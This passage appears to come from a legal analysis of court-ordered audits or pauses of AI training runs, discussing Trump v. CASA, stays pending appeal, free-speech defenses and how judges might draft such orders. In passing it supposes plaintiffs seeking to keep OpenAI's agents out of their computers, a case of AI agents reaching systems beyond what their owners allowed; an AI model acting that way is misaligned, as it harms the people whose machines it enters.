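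*Trump v. CASA* (2025) is only a limited obstacle to a court-ordered audit or pause. In a dispute over birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue universal injunctions, which stop the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who never sued. The decision interprets a federal statute about federal courts, so it doesn't bind the state judges in Highlands County or San Francisco. It also lets a court give the plaintiff complete relief, even if that relief happens to help others. In the Court's own example, a person sues a neighbor over loud music, and the judge has to order the music turned down, which helps the other neighbors too.

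A federal judge could order a training run stopped, even though the order would also protect people who hadn't sued, if a plaintiff proved that the run was likely to injure them and that no milder order would prevent the injury. In other cases, *CASA* would give the judge a reason to protect only the plaintiffs, for example by ordering OpenAI to keep its agents out of their computers. The nonprofits have another reason to stay in state court, because *CASA* limits only federal courts.

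### The order on hold

A company that loses all of these arguments can ask for a stay, which suspends the order while it appeals. Federal courts consider whether the appeal is likely to succeed, whether the company would suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. The company could easily argue that losing a few months of training time is irreparable, since no later ruling could restore it.

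Free-speech arguments make a stay more likely. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit repeated the rule that losing First Amendment rights even briefly is an irreparable injury. In a 1977 case about a Nazi march in Skokie, Illinois, the Supreme Court held that a state that restrains speech must provide immediate appellate review or allow a stay. A company may therefore raise a doubtful speech defense partly because it could delay the order.

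A stay can delay a court order for years. In 2021, Judge Gonzalez Rogers issued an order about payments in Apple's App Store. An appeals court suspended it the day before it was due to start, and it took effect only in January 2024. A company that releases a model every two months would release about 13 in that time. If a temporary pause were stayed for that long, it could expire before it blocked any releases. An order to test every new model would miss those 13 but could still apply to later ones.

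Judges can limit the damage when they write the order. They can stop its deadlines from running during an appeal, as Biedscheid's order against Meta allows. They could also put an audit and a pause in separate paragraphs, each with its own reasons and evidence, so that an appeals court could suspend the pause and let the audit continue.
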